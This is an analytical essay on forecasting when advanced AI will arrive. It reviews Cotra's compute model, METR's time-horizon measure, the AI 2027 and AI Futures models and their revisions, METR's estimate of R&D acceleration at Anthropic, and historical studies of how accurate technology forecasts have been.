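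Astral Codex Ten calls her date about twenty years too late, but this is by comparison with newer forecasts, since the AI she was forecasting hasn't arrived. Only the growth rates have been put to a real test. Still, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research had explained early on that the range was too narrow because the model treated uncertain rates, such as algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers.

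Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but many people could by 1920, and a curve of steadily improving efficiency doesn't capture that kind of change. He also argued that researchers would find better methods before the 2050s if the existing ones were going to take that long.

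Alexander replies that no such break has come. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The main surprise was that the length of tasks AI can do rose faster after 2024, but he thinks this change was too small to count as a new paradigm. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s. The smooth trends have held for six years, which supports the method. But Yudkowsky's argument also implied that the forecast date was more likely to be too late than too early, and so far the errors have been in that direction.

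### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Computation is an indirect measure, because a company can spend more on training without anyone knowing what the resulting AI will be able to do. Newer forecasting models mostly start from measures of what AI can do. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a set success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes.

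METR needed tasks that would suit both the weak models of 2019 and those of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tests. One has 66 small steps in software work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which experts can make progress for a full eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by timing human experts on each.

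METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks to its task set and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, measured on the revised set, the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is nearly eleven times the second, which amounts to about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

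A long horizon on tests also does not guarantee a long horizon on real work. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models beat people at a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Naam sees a gap between benchmarks and office work, which he attributes partly to the use of tests that a computer can mark, since these favour tidy problems over messy ordinary work. From June to October 2026, the horizon at an 80% success rate for real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. By November METR was describing the abilities most relevant to AI research as both improving fast and "getting harder to measure", in the title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

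### The first AI 2027 model and its critic

The forecast behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to the point where an AI could do the work of a leading company's best programmers, a level then called "Superhuman Coder". In one version of the calculation, the trend was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A curve of that kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

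5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The result is 50 months whether the AI can do one-hour tasks at the start or only one-second tasks. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on the measurement that is supposed to anchor it. titotal also argued that the reasons given for choosing that shape were weak.

Eli Lifland, the co-author who answered him, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended accelerating growth, arguing that the trend must bend upwards at some stage because an AI that outdid people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the trend bends or how sharply. A year later the group listed this as one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend and the disagreement can produce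 vastly different dates (Lifland and colleagues).

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old calculation with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will also match people in "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. In the last stage AI does most of the research, and improvements in AI speed up the research that produces further improvements, though limits on computing power slow this process. Since August 2026 the model has also allowed for the time it takes to train each new system, which makes a very fast take-off less likely.

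These are the main inputs when the model uses time horizons:

| Input | Evidence for it | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon | METR's tests | Which success rate to use, and how far tests resemble real work |
| Doubling time | METR's results for successive AI systems | Which period to trust, and whether growth will accelerate |
| Horizon at which coding counts as automated | None | The level itself |
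| Improvement in research taste | A few early tests | How fast it will rise, and how much it speeds up research |
| Correction of the final result | None | How much the model has left out |

Such judgements can move the forecast date, as the April 2026 revision shows. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for moving their dates earlier, including two changes to inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based on METR's new tests and further analysis. He also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

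A simplified calculation gives an idea of the effect. It starts from the 27 minutes of December 2025, counts a year as 2,000 working hours, and assumes that the doubling time stays the same:

| | Needs a 3-year horizon | Needs a 1-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5.5 months | Early 2032 | Mid-2031 |
| Doubles every 4 months | Mid-2030 | End of 2029 |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by more than two years. The full model gave earlier dates than these because it lets progress accelerate. At least some measurements support the new doubling time, but the new requirement, which moves the date by six to nine months in this example, is based on one man's impression of one model.

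### Speed-up in place of time horizon

By August 2026 the group preferred a different measure, "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assumed that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

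None of the three numbers is a direct measurement. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated 4. Taken literally, the company's surveys also implied that the extra speed was doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected this to 3.5 months, because the latest model had been unusually good for its time, and Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

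| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 2 months, straight from the surveys | About May 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, the full model's middle value | September 2028 |

The group also tried extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold annual growth from then on. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. This is a weak reason because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the group conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing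 inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own values for it.

### Where the dates went

Since the group has forecast several milestones, it's easy to compare the wrong ones. These are the medians for the Automated Coder only:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| New model, winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
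| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*AI 2027* is not in the table because its April 2025 forecasts were for different events. Lifland's median then was 2030 for the Superhuman Coder, a somewhat stronger system than the Automated Coder. He must therefore have expected the Automated Coder by 2030 at the latest, so his date of early 2032 the following winter was a real delay of a year or more. Kokotajlo's 2028 was for the start of the intelligence explosion. The group confirmed in February 2026 that their timelines had lengthened over 2025. Their timelines then shortened, and within about eight months Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved two years earlier.

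The November update is about a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. By 10 November, less than three months later, they and their co-authors all thought 2027 likely, about three years earlier than Lifland's August median.

### How well AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for others to check. An early check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that in September 2025 reality was about one month behind the scenario. It also noted that these first predictions were the easiest to verify.

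In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress overall had moved at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They calculated this by first averaging within categories such as computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. A later note raised the 65% to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

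This average hides large differences. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while uplift, the measure closest to AI's real effect on research, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Uplift scored poorly partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. AI companies' revenue stood at 80% of the prediction, though one of the graders pointed out in a reply to the article that it had since overtaken it. The scenario was nearly right about the automation of coding in early 2026. Its prediction that the Chinese government would take over the country's AI projects in the middle of the year hadn't come true.

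Kokotajlo also used the grades to forecast. He reasoned in August that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates assume that the scenario has the right steps in the right order and is wrong only about speed, which the early results can't establish.

### The surprise of November 2026

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It published the report on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

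Lifland and colleagues combined these figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. One simple way to get this figure is to take 80% of the increase in METR's more exact estimate of 1.9, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. That estimate put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. The group's own model also failed here, since in August even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

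They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
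| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The last row also has the problem that it keeps runs that were very unlikely under the model, then uses the same model to project what happens next. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, to match the earlier evidence, the dates were later.

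An outcome with a 4% chance does happen now and then, but it should also make a forecaster doubt the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she was 90% sure the model was sound, and that a speed-up of this size had a 40% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, her confidence in the model should be

(0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 47%

Lifland and colleagues did look for the fault, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

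### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The surprise may also come from METR's figure. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI causes 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only 1.24. That would not be surprising, because the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

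The public part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of a benchmark index maintained by Epoch AI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the analyst's choices, which can push the estimate below 1.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some estimates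 of the speed-up reached 12 times.

Less evidence is available for the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. Most of the remaining reasoning is missing because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster.

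The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the public part. METR's researchers saw both, took no money from Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they reported that much of the redacted part had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones, METR also disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's revised rules would now require someone in that position to step aside. OpenAI published richer data to support its more modest finding about its own progress. Forecasters outside these companies can reasonably move their dates earlier because of the METR report, but they cannot check whether three years is the right amount.

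### What a model adds to a guess

Because Cotra wrote down a rate of algorithmic progress, Crox could replace it with a measured one and get a new date. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had already noticed how little research supported Cotra's number. If she had said only "the 2050s", nobody could have worked out what was wrong with her forecast. Similarly, the AI Futures Project could use its August forecast to measure how surprised to be in November. Someone with only a vague sense that AI was coming soon could have absorbed the same news without noticing any mistake.

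A model also makes people keep their forecasts consistent with their assumptions. If Kokotajlo holds that uplift is 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months and that an uplift of 20 is enough for an Automated Coder, he can't also expect steady growth to produce one in 2035. He has to change one of the numbers or explain why the trend will break. Two people whose forecasts differ by several years can look for the input they disagree on.

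But the precision of the output is misleading. Cotra's model and Kokotajlo's August version both gave low odds to developments that their authors soon took seriously, and both underestimated the pace of progress. The forecasters know their ranges are too narrow and widen them by hand. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt this was too confident, so he used his own judgement to lower the published figures to 60% and 80%.

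It is hard to tell whether such corrections help. The 2025 model predicted the Superhuman Coder for December 2028, and Lifland overrode it with 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he wrote that his own date looked more accurate. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That system would have to automate coding and much else, so if he is right, even the model's date was too late.

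## How accurate have expert predictions about technology been?

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of the arrival dates in the sections above. But the target dates of many older forecasts about other technologies have passed, and several researchers have studied how accurate those forecasts were.

Popular lists of failed predictions, such as one in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quote Lord Kelvin ruling out heavier-than-air flight and Albert Einstein seeing no prospect of nuclear energy. These examples are poor evidence of how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for being wrong. If experts made 1,000 predictions and 95% came true, the 50 failures would still fill a long list. A list of successes would be biased in the same way. A fair test has to grade every prediction in a set chosen without regard to the outcome.

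Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted their own field no better than other people did, and general technical expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions that nothing would change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so wrongly predicting no change was no more typical than wrongly predicting change.

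### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each item from 1 ("bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for one that hadn't come true yet. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

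Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts passed. Averaging the judges' scores can give odd results near the pass mark. If six judges give an item a 2 and two give it a 3, it averages 2.25 and fails, although three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

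The best-rated items included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included mining with nuclear explosives and two predictions of human hibernation. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume this would continue.

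The assumption that trends would continue failed in other fields. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. Projecting a trend works only while the trend lasts, and in 1967 it wasn't obvious which trends would last.

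Whether 45% is a good score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to happen, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser chooses the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1 to 5 to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. Anything on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. On that reading they were badly overconfident, though getting 45 of 100 such varied predictions right might still be respectable.

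### Scoring the date as well as the event

Albright's judges checked only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. A larger project for the US Department of Defense also checked whether innovations arrived near the predicted year. In the 2012 study, Carie Mullins and her team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports results from the same research programme, apparently using an earlier set of about 300 forecasts.

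The programme counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as successful if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The rule is generous to long forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005, but the prediction still passes because the rule allows a 28-year forecast about eight years either way.

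In Fye and colleagues' study, only 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were successful, as were 14% of those looking further ahead. Of the nine characteristics the team examined, only the time range and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate. Experts' forecasts most often described events that eventually happened, so the team concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and numerical methods at predicting *when*.

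The second half of that conclusion has held up better than the first. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, which covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and found that 35% had succeeded. For technology alone the figure was 37%. These are the results for the main methods, without 12 forecasts whose dates were extremely far off:

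| Method | Happened within the allowed window | Happened at all | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Trends described in words | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Here the experts came last on both questions. But nearly all of their forecasts came from a 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer for RAND, so the last row mostly measures that report's accuracy. The report was one of the hardest to grade. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but they already had the bazooka in 1942. The graders suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant.

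Mullins compared these success rates with random guessing. Someone who picked a year at random from the next 36, for an imaginary event equally likely to happen in any of the next 59, would succeed 21% of the time. She concluded that every method beat this, but that can't be right for expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time. She tested only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and a method could pass without being better. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the experts, because the imaginary event always happens eventually and many of the real ones didn't. Muehlhauser doesn't find the baseline convincing.

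It is still useful for checking another of the report's conclusions, that accuracy doesn't fall with distance once a forecast is at least ten years long:

| Length of forecast | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23–38% |

Success rates were similar for short-range and long-range forecasts, but the window in which a forecast counts as correct grows from 7 years for a 10-year forecast to 19 years for a 30-year one. Luck therefore accounts for more of the successes at longer ranges. At ten years, forecasters did almost three times as well as a random guess. Beyond twenty, their advantage was much smaller, and it may have disappeared for the longest forecasts.

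Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In the 2018 data, this finding is based on the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. If an event hasn't happened, there is no date to compare with the prediction, so the forecast is left out of the average, even if the predicted year has passed and the forecast was therefore too early. Counting those forecasts would shift the balance towards predictions that were too early.

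### Why one study found 76%

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. The two US Army scientists collected 81 statements about ground-warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior army technologists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge, giving each a score from 0 to 1, including partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

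Kott and Perconti's figure is more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found at long range, probably largely because the two studies defined a correct forecast differently. Kott and Perconti only required a technology to exist by 2020 in any country, as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use, even if it wasn't widespread. If a technology forecast to take 25 years had arrived ten years early, they would have counted the forecast as fully correct, while Fye and colleagues would have counted it as wrong.

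It was reasonable to judge the forecasts by what engineers could build rather than what armies had. Armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, so its spread depends on wars and budgets as much as on engineering. The 0.76 score therefore doesn't measure how well the forecasts predicted adoption. On an even looser measure, whether the forecast pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, 89% of the statements passed.

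Kott and Perconti found the same split between fields as Albright. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. They don't know why, though they suspect that the nature and maturity of the technologies matter. They acknowledge that they graded only what the forecasters predicted, and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters never mentioned. Almost all research of this kind has the same gap.

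### Forecasts that came with a range

Few of these predictions came with probabilities, so they can't show whether the forecasters knew how likely they were to be wrong. Energy researchers have run better tests by asking experts for low, middle and high estimates of a future cost.

Wiser, Rand and colleagues surveyed wind-power specialists in 2015 and again in 2020, and compared the results in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). Between the surveys, costs fell far more than the specialists had predicted. The costs forecast for 2050 in the second survey were about half those forecast in the first.

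In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues set experts against two simple formulas. One, known as Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost after t years = C₀ × (1 − a)ᵗ

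cost after n doublings of total production = C₀ × (1 − b)ⁿ

Here C₀ is the starting cost, and a and b are rates estimated from past data. The team fitted these formulas to the data available at various past dates and added ranges based on how irregular the trends had been. They then compared the forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' middle estimates were closer. But almost all the forecasts, from both experts and formulas, underestimated progress.

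Kahn and Wiener expected too much progress and the energy experts expected too little, so simply moving expert forecasts later or earlier would not reliably correct them. Overconfidence was the more consistent error. The actual results for wind and solar power often fell outside the range between the experts' high and low estimates.

### Is anything predictable beyond ten years?

Many people believe that expert forecasts are no better than chance after about five years. The claim comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts to make forecasts covering periods of 1 to 25 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gave them fixed options, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could calculate how well random guessing, his "dart-throwing chimp", would do.

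When Muehlhauser checked Tetlock's findings, he saw that accuracy had declined *towards* chance, but by less than he had expected from hearing about them. Tetlock's "long-term" group consisted mostly of forecasts for three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year ones had come due, so the study provided little evidence about longer ranges. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the 25-year forecasts. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but not changes to national borders.

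Muehlhauser hoped to learn from the record of older long-range forecasts but concluded that he could learn little from it. Most of the forecasts include no probabilities. Nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so there is no way to tell hard predictions from easy ones. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, since even the most famous exercises had no plan to check the results. Where one method did better than another, people may have used it on easier questions.

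His colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), was more optimistic. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Since the three were famous for their stories, he wasn't selecting people for having been right. The results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead:

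| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear | Same share for "difficult" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Asimov also expected cars to float a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thinks that getting nearly half of such specific predictions right with little effort suggests that careful people can make useful long-range forecasts. But his evidence is mainly about what would happen rather than when, because most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually assigned these the average range of the same author's dated predictions.

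Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the predictions of futurists sampled from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had done badly. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% accuracy, Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found several others too vague to score. He blames their habit of applying one big idea to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Kurzweil had rounded the rate up and assumed it would accelerate, whereas Luu found that it was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and was steady or slowing.

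People who knew a subject deeply did better in Luu's review. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu admits that he picked these better forecasters from memory, and this kind of selection makes lists of successful predictions unreliable.

Karnofsky and Luu assess partly different groups of people, and neither has a baseline for how well an ordinary informed person would score. Their figures are still a strong reason to check how a futurist arrived at a date before accepting it, but they don't justify ignoring every long-range forecast. Asimov and Clarke were right too often, on matters too specific, for luck to be a good explanation.

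### How the grader changes the grade

An article that Luu quotes gives Kurzweil's predictions an accuracy of 86%, counting 115 of 147 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list the article cited and got 7%. A gap this large is possible only because the score depends so much on how the grader interprets the wording of the predictions.

Some old predictions can't be graded until someone decides what they mean. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary to make such decisions consistent. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. The team treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded predictions with "may" or "could".

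Treating hedged forecasts as definite predictions makes the grading fairer between forecasters but discards what they said about their own doubts. Suppose a forecaster calls ten events "likely", meaning a 60% chance for each, and six of them happen. Her estimate matched the results, but a study that ignores the word "likely" records four failures. Kott and Perconti did this when they turned "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into a flat statement that the technology would exist. They also pooled sources that contradicted each other. One said that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another said they wouldn't, so at least one had to be wrong, however good the forecasters were as a group.

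A sample of forecasts can be skewed before anyone grades it, because famous books and government reports stay in libraries while most private forecasts disappear. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts she considered assessable, partly for lack of time and partly because she couldn't find good enough records. If events that happened leave more evidence than events that didn't, the forecasts she couldn't verify were less accurate than the ones she could.

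Hindsight is harder to remove, because graders know how things turned out. Arb's staff had to estimate how surprising each prediction would have been when it was made, and they rated it difficult if it went well beyond existing trends. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on others, though one would expect them to do worse. They made only 45 difficult predictions between them, so the result could be chance, or a bold prediction may look more impressive to a grader once it has come true. People also disagree about difficulty even when they know the outcome. Arb lowered the rating of Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, and Karnofsky thinks that was a mistake.

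### When the technology has no precedent

Extending a measured trend has the best record of any forecasting method, but it requires past measurements. In 1967 a forecaster could plot the falling price of computing but had no similar data for human hibernation, and both hibernation forecasts were among the four worst on Kahn and Wiener's list. As with the AI models above, a forecaster may have a trend for an ingredient of a technology but have to guess how much of it is needed. In that case, the good record of trend forecasts applies to the ingredient but not to the arrival date.

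Meng and colleagues could base the width of their forecast range on how irregular costs had been in the past. A technology that nobody has built has no such record, so experts have to judge how wide the range should be, and they have tended to make it too narrow.

Many of the forecasts that Gordon and Helmer's experts made in 1964 concerned things that didn't yet exist. About one in six of the expert forecasts in Mullins's data came true within the allowed window. Two-thirds of the events hadn't happened by the time she checked, and the dates of the rest were wrong by ten years on average. One old, vaguely worded report can't be used to estimate the success rate of new forecasts, but it's a good reason to ask separately whether a technology will arrive and when, as LEAP did for AGI, and to expect the dates to be off by a decade.

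## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest of these passed long ago. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists all three.

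Because this list includes only failed predictions, it can't show how often people were wrong. Its standard for failure is also strict. It includes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 statement that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century, though someone who says that may still see an almost 50% chance that it won't happen.

The famous optimists weren't typical of their colleagues. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public statements from before 1980, which all put AI less than 30 years away, and at an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie. The median answer in the survey was 50 years, longer than in most later surveys. Michie apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough, but at least half of his respondents must have chosen 50 years or more.

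### A collection of 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used far more predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median if several experts had answered together. If someone gave a date only for a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. Some of this was guesswork. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, people probably mean much the same thing by "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", but his method could give them dates 50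 years apart.

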